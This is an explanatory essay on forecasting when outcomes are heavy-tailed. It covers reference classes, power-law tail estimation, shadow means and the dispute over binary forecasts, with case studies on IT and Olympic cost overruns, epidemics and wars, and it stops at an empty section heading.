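# Forecasting large jumps in AI capability when base rates mislead

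## Base rates, reference classes and heavy tails

A forecaster who wants to know how long a new tunnel will take to dig can look up how long earlier tunnels took. A reference class is the set of past cases that the forecaster judges similar enough to learn from, and an outcome's base rate is how often it occurred in that class. If 30 of 100 comparable tunnels opened late, the base rate of lateness is 30%, which is a sensible starting estimate before considering the geology of the new site.

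Forecasting from base rates works well when cases are roughly alike in size, but much less well when a few enormous cases make up most of the total, as with personal fortunes or deaths in epidemics. A forecaster who relies on what usually happens can then be right about nearly every case and far wrong about the one that matters. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, describe a very spread-out lognormal distribution (one where the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve) in which 85% of observations fall below the mean and half fall below 13% of the mean. Someone who always guessed "below average" would be right 85% of the time but have no idea how large the other 15% can get.

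Forecasters can estimate a rate of AI progress from past years, but researchers disagree about whether AI performance will keep to that rate or at some point leap far ahead of it. That disagreement was one reason the research group AI Impacts, in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), collected leaps in other technologies to see how common they are.

### Reference-class forecasting

The method goes back to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose *Intuitive Prediction* (1977) distinguished two kinds of information. Singular information describes the case at hand, such as a new novel's author, style and plot. Distributional information, which they also call base-rate data, describes how similar cases turned out, such as how well other novels sold. They warned that people rely on singular information even when it is scanty and unreliable.

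Plans are often too optimistic because they depend on many things going right. A building opens on time only if no delivery is late, no workers strike and the weather is good. Each problem is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be substantial. People tend to underestimate that combined chance, and so underestimate how long projects will take, which Kahneman and Tversky called the planning fallacy. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells an example from Kahneman's own experience. A team writing a school curriculum in Israel guessed that it needed 18 to 30 months. When asked how comparable teams had done, the team's curriculum expert said that about 40% had given up and that none of the others he could recall had finished in under seven years. He also thought the present team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and took eight years.

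Reference-class forecasting turns the expert's second answer into a procedure:

1. Choose the class. It has to be broad enough to give usable statistics and narrow enough to be comparable. For a new book, other titles by the same author are the most natural comparison, but the new one could easily fall outside their range. All hardcover novels give plenty of data about a very mixed bag. A change of units sometimes helps: development costs are hard to compare across technologies, percentage cost overruns much less so.
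2. Collect the outcomes. The forecaster needs the spread as well as the average, for instance the share of books that sold more than 15,000 copies.
3. Place the case in the distribution. With no useful knowledge about the case itself, the best single guess is the class average.
4. Adjust for what is special about the case, but only as far as that sort of knowledge has predicted outcomes before.

Kahneman and Tversky gave the adjustment a formula:

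$$\text{forecast} = \text{class average} + \rho \times (\text{intuitive estimate} - \text{class average})$$

Here ρ is the correlation between predictions and outcomes, which is 0 for a useless predictor and 1 for a perfect one. Suppose a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when the class average is 4,000, and can pick the better seller out of two manuscripts 80% of the time. Kahneman and Tversky use that accuracy to estimate ρ as roughly 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, so the corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

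Construction planners use a cruder adjustment. Bent Flyvbjerg, a planning researcher, worked with the consultancy Cowi to assemble classes of finished transport projects for the UK Department for Transport. From August 2004 the department required local authorities to add an "uplift" to their cost estimates, which was larger if the funder would accept less risk of an overrun. The first use was on Edinburgh's planned Tram Line 2. Its promoters had added 25% to a base cost of £255 million for contingencies and optimism, making about £320 million. The engineering firm Ove Arup applied the rail uplifts to the same base cost. For a 50% chance of staying within budget, it had to add 40%, making £357 million, and for an 80% chance, 57%, making £400 million. Planners may depart from the standard uplift if their project is more or less risky than the class, but they need hard evidence, according to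 the *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), on a Canadian hydroelectric scheme; otherwise they reintroduce the optimism that the uplift is meant to correct.

Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged that their procedure, which pulls every estimate toward the class average, is "very unlikely to predict an exceptional outcome". They answered that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly flagging many ordinary ones, which is a bad trade in most situations. Flyvbjerg concedes the same about unprecedented outcomes, but replies that the class still gives the better forecast for most projects.

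This seems right for tunnels and trams. But the defence relies on counting cases, and it gets weaker if one missed case can do more harm than all the false alarms combined. Whether that can happen depends on the tail of the distribution.

### Heavy tails and power laws

The tail of a distribution is the part that covers its rare, large values. A heavy tail shrinks more slowly than an exponential, so that extreme values carry much of the total. Under an exponential, every fixed step upward cuts the chance of going higher by the same factor, and very large values soon become practically impossible. Under a power law, the most important heavy-tailed case, it takes a fixed *multiple* to do that:

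$$P(X > x) = \left(\frac{m}{x}\right)^{\alpha} \quad \text{for } x \text{ above the minimum } m$$

A lower tail exponent α means a heavier tail and larger extremes. With α = 1, one case in 10 exceeds ten times the minimum and one in 100 exceeds a hundred times it. With α = 3, those chances fall to one in 1,000 and one in a million.

The populations of American towns vary far more than human heights. In *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, Newman gives the heights of the tallest and shortest men on record as 272 cm and 57 cm, a ratio of 4.8. In the 2000 census, New York had 8 million people and Duffield, Virginia, had 52, a ratio of at least 150,000. If heights varied as much, and the shortest man were still 57 cm tall, the tallest would be about 85 kilometres tall. Wealth is also very unequal. Newman's estimate of the exponent for American wealth implies that the richest 20%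 hold about 86% of it.

Low exponents also break the usual summary statistics. Integrating the chance of exceeding each level gives the mean:

$$E[X] = m + \int_m^\infty \left(\frac{m}{x}\right)^{\alpha} dx = \frac{\alpha m}{\alpha - 1} \quad \text{for } \alpha > 1$$

The mean is infinite for α of 1 or less because the integral grows without limit. The variance depends on the average of X², which is infinite for α of 2 or less. In the survey *Forecasting* (2020), Pasquale Cirillo gives the general rule that the average of X raised to the power p is finite only if α is greater than p.

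An infinite mean sounds like nonsense, since anyone can take a list of real wars and work out an average. What it amounts to in practice, as Newman explains, is that the average swings enormously from one sample to the next. The figure from the cases in hand is then no reliable guide to the next batch. His estimates, converted to the α used here, put familiar quantities on both sides of the two thresholds:

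| Quantity | α | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales of bestselling US books, 1895–1965 | 2.51 | finite | finite |
| Populations of US cities, 2000 | 1.30 | finite | infinite |
| Net worth of the richest Americans, 2003 | 1.09 | finite | infinite |
| Battle deaths in wars relative to population, 1816–1980 | 0.80 | infinite | infinite |

(Newman's own exponents are one higher, because they describe the density of the distribution and not the chance of exceeding a value.)

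These numbers are uncertain, because the book data cover little more than a factor of ten in sales and Newman considers some of his power laws unconfirmed. The true mean for wars must be finite, since no war can kill more people than there are, but the recorded wars follow a curve with no visible upper limit. Many wide distributions are not power laws. The lognormal, for example, also has a heavy tail, though a milder one.

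Still, the thresholds matter for reference-class forecasting. The correction formula needs a class average, which doesn't exist when α is 1 or less. It also needs a correlation, and the ordinary correlation coefficient requires finite variances. Kahneman and Tversky's companion rule for the width of a forecast's range multiplies the range for the class by √(1 − ρ²), so a ρ of 0.4 leaves 92% of it. They state that this assumes things like normal distributions. These methods are reasonable for construction schedules, but when α is near 1 they produce a number that means little, and a forecaster can't tell this from the number alone.

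Nor does it take anything exotic to produce a heavy tail. Taleb and colleagues start from a quantity that grows exponentially, X = eʳ, where r is the total growth over some period. Suppose r follows an ordinary exponential distribution with parameter λ, which has a thin tail. Then

$$P(X > x) = P(r > \ln x) = e^{-\lambda \ln x} = x^{-\lambda}$$

which is a power law with α = λ. Well-behaved uncertainty about growth has become a heavy tail in the thing that grows. So a forecaster can have a decent idea of the growth rate of an epidemic and still have very little idea of its final size.

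### Jumps and trend changes

Technology forecasts usually concern a record that rises over time, and forecasters commonly predict it by trend extrapolation, which assumes that the recent rate of change will continue. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) describes a well-known success. In 1995, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onward, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would pass the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

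A jump is a single advance far above what the earlier trend predicted. AI Impacts measures its size in years of progress at the earlier rate. In its example, a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year. Five years later, a new device raises it to 800. Those 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts calls jumps of 10 to 100 years moderate and longer ones large.

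A trend change is a lasting rise or fall in the rate of progress. In the same example, if progress returns to two units a year after the record reaches 800, the old extrapolation stays 190 units too low, and one correction fixes it. If progress instead runs at 20 units a year, the old extrapolation falls another 18 units behind every year, so correcting the level once doesn't help for long.

A record can both jump and grow faster afterwards. The highest temperature at which any known material superconducts (carries current without resistance) had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1987 a new compound, YBa₂Cu₃O₇, raised it by as much as 140 years of progress at that rate, and it then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year. When the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft set an airspeed record in 1956, the jump was only 19 years, but annual growth in the record went from 16 to 129 miles per hour. For anyone forecasting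 airspeeds in the 1960s, the faster growth surely mattered more than the jump. Chess ratings had neither a large jump nor a change in growth rate in the years that mattered to Russell and Norvig, and AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years in them between 1984 and 2018.

### Three ways a base rate can mislead

Even when the reference class fits and the world has not changed, a forecaster may have too few cases from a heavy-tailed distribution, with none close to the largest possible. *Unpredictability in economic analysis, econometric modeling and forecasting* (Hendry and Mizon, 2014) treats such outliers as a distinct form of unpredictability. Even someone who knew the whole distribution would not know which draw would be extreme, or how extreme. In practice nobody knows the distribution, and forecasters have to estimate its tail from the few large cases observed, which makes extremes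 even harder to predict.

The reference class may also not fit the event being forecast. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. An event belongs to many classes, and its probability depends on which one you choose. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that this affects all the main interpretations of probability, including the one that treats probabilities as personal degrees of belief. For practical forecasters, the problem is most serious with new things. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) says that reference class forecasting does not apply to nuclear power plants of radically different design. Kahneman and Tversky listed the date of an effective cure for leukaemia among questions they considered essentially unique. A forecaster who insists on a base rate for such a question will find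 one, but it may be a precise figure for a different kind of event.

The remaining possibility is that the process has changed since the cases occurred. Hendry and Mizon give the example of the average age at death, which has risen from around 40 to around 80 since 1400. A modern lifespan is an ordinary draw from a new distribution rather than a rare draw from the medieval one. They also show why such a shift is worse for forecasters than missing information. Leaving out some relevant information makes a forecast less precise but still right on average, whereas forecasting from a distribution that has since shifted produces errors in the same direction. Sometimes a different base rate still holds after the change. In rich countries the average age at death has risen by about two days every week since around 1860, apart from a break for the First World War and the influenza that followed,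 so past changes remained a good guide even though past levels did not. Russell and Norvig's chess forecast worked for the same reason, because the ratings of the best programs rose at a steady enough rate to extrapolate.

One surprising observation is often not enough to tell an extreme draw from a change in the process, but the next few help a lot. Extreme draws seldom come twice in a row. In a Pareto distribution with α = 1, one draw in 100 exceeds a hundred times the minimum, but two independent draws in a row both do so only once in 10,000 tries. If the process has changed, the new values cluster around a new centre.

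Technological records complicate this test a little because they don't fall back. Hendry and Mizon point out that an extreme value in the changes of a series permanently shifts its level unless something quickly reverses it. A record stays high after any jump, so its height alone is not evidence that the trend has changed. The evidence is the size of the steps that follow, and a forecaster in 1987 who had seen one astonishing superconductor did not yet have it.

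## Why a sample of past cases understates the extremes

Even in a well-chosen reference class, a short list of past cases usually leaves out the very large ones. When the distribution has a heavy tail, those missing cases account for much of the average.

### What 20 cases leave out

Take a power law with a minimum of 1 and α = 1.5. Its true mean is 1.5/0.5 = 3. Newman also derives how much of the total comes from the largest cases. In terms of the α used here, the top fraction p supplies a share

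$$W = p^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}$$

so the top 1% of cases (everything above about 21.5) supply 0.01^(1/3), or about 22%.

In a sample of 20 cases, the chance that none comes from the top 1% is 0.99²⁰, or 82%. The other 99% of cases supply 78% of the total, so a sample drawn only from them has an expected mean of 3 × 0.78/0.99, or about 2.4. That is a fifth too low, an error many forecasters could accept. The error is much larger with α = 1.1, where the true mean is 11 and a sample without the top 1% averages about 3.8.

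The sample mean is unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible samples equals the true mean. The 18% of samples that contain a top case have means far above the true one, which offset the shortfall in the rest.

| α | True mean | Share of total from top 1% | Expected mean of 20 cases, none from top 1% | Expected mean of 20 cases, at least one from top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.67 | 6% | 1.58 | 2.1 |
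| 1.5 | 3 | 22% | 2.4 | 5.8 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 66% | 3.8 | 43 |

But a forecaster has only one sample, and it is probably one of the low ones. The survey *Forecasting* cites a cautious rule of thumb that anything with an α of 2.5 or less should be treated as unpredictable in practice. This seems strict at 2.5 if you only want the average, since the usual sample is only about 5% low, but it is hard to dispute at 1.1.

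More data helps, but slowly. Taleb (2020), in *What You See and What You Don't See*, splits the true mean at the largest case in the sample and asks how much of it lies above. For a power law with minimum 1 and n cases, the expected hidden part is approximately

$$n^{1/\alpha - 1}\,\Gamma(1 - 1/\alpha)$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For 20 cases this comes to 33% of the true mean at α = 1.5 and 73% at α = 1.1. Halving the hidden part takes eight times as many cases at α = 1.5. At α = 1.1 it takes 2,048 times as many, and few reference classes have 40,000 members. Taleb and colleagues give an even starker figure in their paper on single point forecasts: at α = 1.13, it takes 10¹⁴ observations to match the gain in reliability that 30 observations give for a normal distribution.

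### Records and the size of the excess

A forecaster can't learn about extremes from how often past records fell. *Extremes and Records* (2019) explains why. If n + 1 cases are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each is equally likely to be the largest, so the chance that the last one sets a record is 1/(n + 1). After 20 cases, that chance is about 5%, whether the cases are human heights or fortunes.

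The tail does determine how large the new record is. Under a power law, the chance that a case above the old record r is also above 2r is

$$P(X > 2r \mid X > r) = \frac{(m/2r)^{\alpha}}{(m/r)^{\alpha}} = 2^{-\alpha}$$

Under a power law with tail exponent α, the chance that a new record at least doubles the old one doesn't depend on how extreme the old record was. That chance is 35% at α = 1.5 and 47% at α = 1.1. For a normal distribution with mean zero and an old record at three standard deviations, the chance that a new record reaches six is less than one in a million. Records could fall equally often under both kinds of distribution, so a forecaster who tracked only their frequency could not tell which was much more dangerous.

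The 1/(n + 1) rule, which gives the chance that the next observation sets a record, assumes independent draws with no trend. In 100 such draws, the expected number of records is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about five. A technology that has set 30 records in 100 observations is almost certainly improving over time, so the rule will badly understate the chance that the next observation sets another.

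The same cancelling gives the mean excess, the average amount by which cases pass a threshold u. Above u, a power law is again a power law with the same α and with u as its minimum, so its mean there is αu/(α − 1). Subtracting u leaves

$$E[X - u \mid X > u] = \frac{u}{\alpha - 1} \quad \text{for } \alpha > 1$$

Under a power law with α = 1.5, the mean excess over a threshold is twice the threshold, so cases above 10 average 30 and cases above 100 average 300. Under an exponential distribution, the mean excess is the same at every threshold. Under a normal distribution, it shrinks as the threshold rises, and cases more than three standard deviations above the mean exceed that mark by only 0.28 of a standard deviation on average. So under a power law, a forecaster who learns that something has passed a high threshold should raise their estimate of how much further it will go.

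This also gives a quick check for heavy tails. If the data follow a power law, plotting the average excess over a threshold against the threshold itself gives a rising straight line. But the right-hand end of the plot, which matters most to the forecaster, tends to be erratic because it is based on only a handful of cases.

### The shadow mean

If the sample probably lacks the most extreme cases, the forecaster can fit a curve to the tail and compute the mean from the curve. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, call the result a shadow mean. In the example above, a forecaster who worked out that α was 1.5 would report a mean of 3, even if the 20 observed cases averaged 2.4.

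Their own data, on 565 armed conflicts, needed an extra step. The fitted tail had an α of about 0.63, so its mean was infinite. To get a finite one, they set an upper limit H at 7.2 billion, the world population in 2015, and stretched the scale so that H moved out to infinity:

$$z = L - H \ln\left(\frac{H - y}{H - L}\right)$$

Here y is the number of deaths and L the lower threshold. For wars much smaller than H, z is almost equal to y, so the stretching barely changes the observed data. They fitted a generalised Pareto distribution (a standard curve for values above a high threshold) to the stretched values, then converted the curve back into deaths and calculated its mean up to H. For wars with more than 145,000 deaths, after scaling to the 2015 population, the sample mean was 17.7 million and the shadow mean 36.9 million. Over a range of thresholds, the shadow mean was between 1.85 and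 2.88 times the sample mean. A chapter on the same subject in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) gives a ratio of three or more.

The shadow mean depends little on the exact upper limit, since raising that limit to 9 billion moves the estimate only to 40.4 million. It depends much more on the shape of the curve beyond the data. According to Cirillo and Taleb, no conflict has killed more than 19% of the people then alive, yet with their fitted values, conflicts worse than that supply roughly half of the shadow mean. The estimate is therefore only as good as the fitted tail, though I don't think that favours the sample mean, which in effect sets the contribution of such conflicts to zero.

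### Estimating the tail exponent

Fortunately, α is easier to estimate than the mean. If X follows a power law with minimum m, then ln(X/m) follows an ordinary exponential distribution with mean 1/α, which has a thin tail. Averaging the logarithms and inverting the result gives the Hill estimator:

$$\hat\alpha = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln(x_i/m)}$$

One enormous case has limited influence on the estimated tail exponent. Suppose 20 cases give an estimate of 1.5, and someone then finds that the largest was 70, not 7. The estimate falls to about 1.28, while the sample mean rises by 3.15, which would more than double the mean.

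The standard error is roughly α̂/√n. With 20 cases and an estimate of 1.5, that is 0.34, and one standard error either way corresponds to true means from 2.2 to about 7. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, suggest that reliable estimates need at least about 50 cases. They also warn against the popular shortcut of fitting a straight line to a histogram on logarithmic axes. On 10,000 artificial data points with a true α of 1.5 (converted to the α used here), two versions of the shortcut gave 0.39 and 0.19, while the Hill estimator gave 1.50.

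Real data rarely follow a power law over their whole range, so the forecaster also has to decide where the tail starts. Starting too low includes cases that follow some other curve, while starting too high discards scarce data. Clauset and colleagues choose the starting point that minimizes the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the data and the fitted curve. A newer approach, in *Estimating the tail index of Pareto-type distributions from geometric records* (2026), uses records and near-records.

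The formula returns an α for any data, even when the tail is not a power law, so Clauset and colleagues add two tests. The first generates many artificial data sets from the fitted power law, fits a new power law to each, and counts how many lie further from their own fitted curve than the real data do from theirs. They reject the power law if 10% or fewer of the artificial data sets do. The second test compares how probable the data are under the power law and under an alternative such as the lognormal, and checks whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

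With 100 or fewer cases, artificial data from a lognormal, or even from a thin-tailed exponential, typically passed the first test as a power law. Of 24 real data sets that researchers had thought might follow power laws, 17 passed, but the second test ruled out the lognormal for only one. Among the quantities in Newman's table, book sales, city populations and wars could plausibly follow either distribution, while the wealth of the richest Americans failed the first test.

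A lognormal and a power law are hard to tell apart because a lognormal bends so gradually. A lognormal variable whose natural logarithm has mean 0 and standard deviation 2 has a 12% chance of exceeding 10 and a 1.1% chance of exceeding 100. A power law through the same two points differs from it by only about 15% halfway between them on a logarithmic scale, too small a difference for a few dozen cases to reveal. But the chance of exceeding 10,000 is about one in 13,000 under the power law and about one in 490,000 under the lognormal. A forecaster whose data stop at 100 has to choose between the two curves on other grounds, such as knowledge of the process that generates the cases.

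### The dispute over yes-or-no forecasts

Forecasters could also use judgement to estimate extremes. The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran tournaments in which people gave probabilities for yes-or-no questions, and he studied the most accurate participants, known as superforecasters. Tournaments commonly use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. People have disagreed for over a decade about whether a good Brier score is any evidence that a forecaster can estimate the size of extremes.

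In *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013), Taleb and Tetlock agreed that yes-or-no bets are largely immune to extreme surprises, while open-ended exposures are sensitive to them. They later disagreed about what this meant for forecasting tournaments. Taleb and colleagues called using tournaments to assess tail risks a "masquerade", and Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022) that tournaments were never meant for that purpose.

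The mathematical case against tournaments is clearest in the rejoinder by Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*. For a threshold K, the part of the mean that comes from cases above K is

$$G_K = K\,P(X > K) + \int_K^\infty P(X > x)\,dx$$

A yes-or-no question about K concerns only the probability in the first term. With α = 1.5, a minimum of 1 and K = 100, that probability is one in 1,000, so the first term is 0.1, while the second is 0.2. Multiplying the threshold by the probability would therefore miss two-thirds of the expected harm, even if the probability were perfectly accurate. Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, compares this with the normal distribution, where the same calculation at a one-in-10,000 threshold misses only about 6%.

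The probability and size of large events can even move in opposite directions. Taleb's example is a lognormal distribution whose mean stays fixed while its spread grows. When the standard deviation of the logarithm rises from 1 to 2, the chance of exceeding the mean falls from 31% to 16%, but the share of the total that comes from those cases rises from 69% to 84%. A forecaster who tracked only the probability would correctly report that large events had become rarer, which readers could easily find reassuring.

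Tetlock and colleagues don't dispute the mathematics. Their tournaments, sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, were meant to improve analysts' answers to questions that would resolve soon. The organisers deliberately picked events that experts thought 10% to 90% likely. On more than 400 such questions over four years, the superforecasting programme's Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its comparison groups, which included a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information.

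Tetlock and colleagues argue that forecasting skill complements precaution. Any warning system that misses fewer events will raise more false alarms, but better forecasters raise fewer false alarms for the same share of events caught. In their illustrative curves, superforecasters who catch half of the real events raise false alarms on 16% of the non-events, against 31% for ordinary forecasters. Where to set the alarm is a value judgement. But the advantage nearly disappears for someone who must catch almost every event. Catching 99% of events means false alarms on 90% of non-events for superforecasters and 96% for ordinary forecasters. Tetlock and colleagues concede that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the gains to fall toward zero as events get rarer. Nobody had tested how rare events must be for that to happen.

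Their better argument is that precaution needs probabilities too. People can tell worst-case stories about genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider, and a society that acted on every such story would have to ban a great deal. Taleb and colleagues restrict their precautionary rule to systemic risks from processes that multiply, such as contagion. That leaves fewer stories to act on, but people must still decide how implausible a story must be before they may ignore it, which is a probability judgement even if unstated.

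Some useful quantities can also be estimated when the tail is heavy. The median of a power law with minimum m is m × 2^(1/α), which exists even when the mean is infinite. At α = 0.8, it is about 2.4 times the minimum. At the same α, 16% of cases exceed ten times the minimum, and 100 cases are enough to estimate that share to within about four percentage points. Taleb and colleagues acknowledge that the chance of passing a threshold can be forecastable when the mean is not. A tournament can therefore reward real skill at forecasting how often wars or epidemics pass a given size, provided that past cases have passed it reasonably often.

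In their rejoinder, Taleb and colleagues go further and conclude that skill at estimating such probabilities provides no information about expected size. That seems too strong, because the integral in their formula consists entirely of yes-or-no probabilities, one for each threshold. If the tail is a power law, the probabilities of exceeding two thresholds are enough to find its exponent, α. If forecasters give a 10% chance of exceeding 10 and a 1% chance of exceeding 100, α is 1 and the mean is infinite. Lowering the second probability to 0.5% raises α to about 1.3 and makes the mean finite.

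Tournament scores can hardly distinguish a forecast of 1% from one of 0.5%. If the true chance is 0.5%, the expected Brier score of the 1% forecast is only 0.000025 worse, a difference far too small to detect in a few hundred questions. For work on tails, Tetlock and colleagues recommend asking for whole distributions and using a logarithmic score, which heavily penalises anyone who gives a tiny probability to something that then happens.

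## How forecasts fared where outcomes are heavy-tailed

Few people who budget for a software project or prepare for an epidemic estimate how heavy the tail of possible outcomes is. Most rely on an average, a customary allowance or their own judgement. Records of project costs, epidemics, wars and investments show how large the errors can be. Earthquakes are also heavy-tailed, but base rates are still useful for forecasting them.

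### Project costs

*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) compared estimated and actual costs for 4,677 IT projects at firms and US government agencies. The median project cost what its planners had estimated, but the mean cost was 1.8 times the estimate. The worst overrun was on a job to customise workflow software, which had a budget of $1,500 and cost $425,000.

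The 495 projects that cost more than twice their estimates, about 11% of the total, fit a power law with α = 1.3. (The paper gives the exponent of the density, 2.3.) On that curve, one in eight of these projects would cost more than ten times its estimate. The real share was higher, because the data lie above the curve in that range.

Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2013), in *Overspend?*, compared public-sector IT projects with a thin-tailed model in which nearly 99 out of 100 projects end between 30% under budget and 25% over it. Of the actual projects, 18 out of 100 went more than 25% over budget. Planners had typically included a contingency of no more than 15%.

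Budgeting from past averages would have helped less than one might expect. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) reports an average overrun of 27% across 1,471 projects. One project in six overran by 200% on average, so the others must have averaged about 8% under budget. A manager who added 27% to every budget would have reserved too much for most projects and far too little for the rest. *Double Whammy* (2013) cites an even more lopsided case, in which an organisation's 867 projects overran by 286% on average, although the median project came in 38% under budget.

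Earlier studies were also too small to reveal the worst cases. One covered 72 projects and found a maximum overrun of 525%, or 6.25 times the estimate. Under a power law, the largest of n cases grows roughly as n^(1/α). With α = 1.3, going from 72 projects to 4,677 should multiply the maximum by about 25, to around 155 times the estimate. The actual maximum was 280 times the estimate, which is fairly close for a prediction about a single extreme case.

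The power law fits these data better than a lognormal does, but its exponent, α, is less certain. In a 2020 paper, much of the same team listed α for IT overruns as 0.9, which would make the mean infinite. In the 2022 paper, the team also concludes that the average overrun does not exist, because the estimate of α falls below 1 if the tail starts anywhere between 7 and 19 times the budget. That conclusion seems too strong. With α = 1.3, projects that cost more than twice the estimate average 8.7 times the estimate. If the other 89% cost about what planners expected, the overall mean is 1.8 times the estimate, the same as in the sample. A plain average of nearly 5,000 projects was probably adequate, but an average of 50 could easily have been far too low.

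In *Regression to the Tail*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Lunn (2020) found usable estimates and final costs for only 19 of the 30 Olympic Games between 1960 and 2016. All 19 went over budget, by a median of 118% and a mean of 172% after adjusting for inflation. Montreal in 1976 went over by 720%.

The organisers' allowances were tiny by comparison. London's bid for the 2012 Games included a contingency of 4.3%, and costs overran by 76%. Beijing's bid for the 2022 Winter Games included 9.1%, which the International Olympic Committee described as in line with the risk at previous Games. A host who used the 19 overruns as a simple reference class and wanted an 80% chance of staying within budget would have added about 280%, which is much closer to the record than the official allowance.

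Flyvbjerg and colleagues estimated that the tail exponent α is between 1.2 and 1.7, though a lognormal fits about as well. From these curves they estimated an expected overrun of between 170% and 750%. The top estimate deserves little weight because it comes from a curve with a median overrun of 81%, well below the actual 118%. The standard error of that curve's α is also almost 0.3, so the data are compatible even with an infinite mean.

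Their intermediate estimate of 259% also needs correcting, because it describes only Games that overran by at least 49.5%. Including the four that did better lowers it to about 209%, only moderately above the sample mean. Their advice to hosts may also be too mild. They tell cities to plan for a 20% risk that costs triple, but six of the 19 Games (32%) cost more than three times their estimates.

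### Epidemics

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, collected 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000 and the mean was 4.9 million. For epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, they estimated the tail exponent α at about 0.6. Using the world population as the upper limit on deaths, they calculated a shadow mean of 7 million for all 72 epidemics. The plain average was about 30% lower than this estimate.

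They published this in April 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, and criticised people who compared deaths from infectious disease with deaths from car accidents or falls from ladders. One fall doesn't cause others, so next year's total will be close to this year's. An infection can spread to others, so a low death toll so far is weak evidence about the final one. For the same reason, they objected to basing precautions on the average outcome of an epidemic model.

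*Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (Corral, 2020) challenged the power law by showing that a lognormal fits all 72 epidemics well. Corral used the lognormal to generate 72 artificial death tolls, and their graphs looked much like the ones Cirillo and Taleb had interpreted as signs of an infinite mean. The power law did as well as the lognormal only for the 21 largest epidemics, those above about 350,000 deaths. The power law's exponent also kept rising as the minimum death toll rose, as happens when someone fits a power law to lognormal data.

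Corral is probably right that the data cannot establish an infinite mean. Cirillo and Taleb estimated 1/α at 1.62 with a standard error of 0.52, so values below 1, which give a finite mean, are little more than one standard error away. But Corral's lognormal and Cirillo and Taleb's curve both imply that the historical average is too low, even though their tails have different shapes. Excluding impossible death tolls above 7.7 billion, the fitted lognormal has a mean of about 11 million, more than twice the historical average.

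The frequency of epidemics has also changed over time. Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, studied four centuries of outbreaks and measured intensity as deaths divided by world population and by duration. In a conference summary, Marani and colleagues put the yearly chance of an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza at 0.27% to 1.75% since 1600, depending on the period. A forecaster who used one rate for all four centuries could have been off several-fold even if they had modelled the tail correctly. The team also estimated a 2% yearly chance of a pandemic with an impact similar to Covid-19, which surprised them, according to Duke-NUS's *Large pandemics are statistically more likely than we thought*.

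### Wars and the long peace

The median war between states since 1823 killed 7,900 people in battle, and the Second World War killed 16.6 million, about 2,100 times as many (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025, *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*). *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) examined the 95 such wars that began between 1823 and 2003 and found that the 51 largest fit a power law with α of about 0.53.

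With a tail this heavy, long quiet periods are normal, and people have often taken them for progress. The survey *Forecasting* quotes an author who thought wars were clearly becoming less frequent because his country had until recently been at peace for nearly forty years. Many scholars have made a similar argument about the "long peace" after 1945.

Clauset tested whether the long peace needs a special explanation. He counted a war as large if it killed at least 26,625 people in battle, the threshold for the top quarter of wars. Large wars began about once every 6.2 years between 1823 and 1939, but only once every 12.8 years between 1940 and 2003. He then simulated many alternative histories, keeping the real starting dates and giving each war a size drawn at random from the 95 real ones. The risk of war never changed in these histories, yet 62% of them contained a 64-year period with as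 few large wars as the long peace. The post-war pattern would have to continue for about 100 more years before it became statistically distinguishable from luck.

Cirillo and Taleb reached a similar conclusion from their longer list of conflicts. Wars that killed more than 5 million people occurred 93 years apart on average. If such wars begin at random at that rate, the chance of none in a given 60-year period is about 52%.

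These results show that the record is too short to establish a decline, though one may still have taken place. Clauset acknowledges that with only 95 wars, the test could have missed a moderate change. The simulations also reuse real war sizes, so they can't produce a war deadlier than the Second World War. They give a 43% chance of a war at least that deadly within 100 years, which is roughly what one such war in 181 years would suggest.

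Dividing war deaths by world population makes almost any steady series of wars look like a decline, because the population has grown so much. Clauset objects that this treats everyone on Earth as contributing equally to every war, as if doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen deadlier.

### Patents and venture investments

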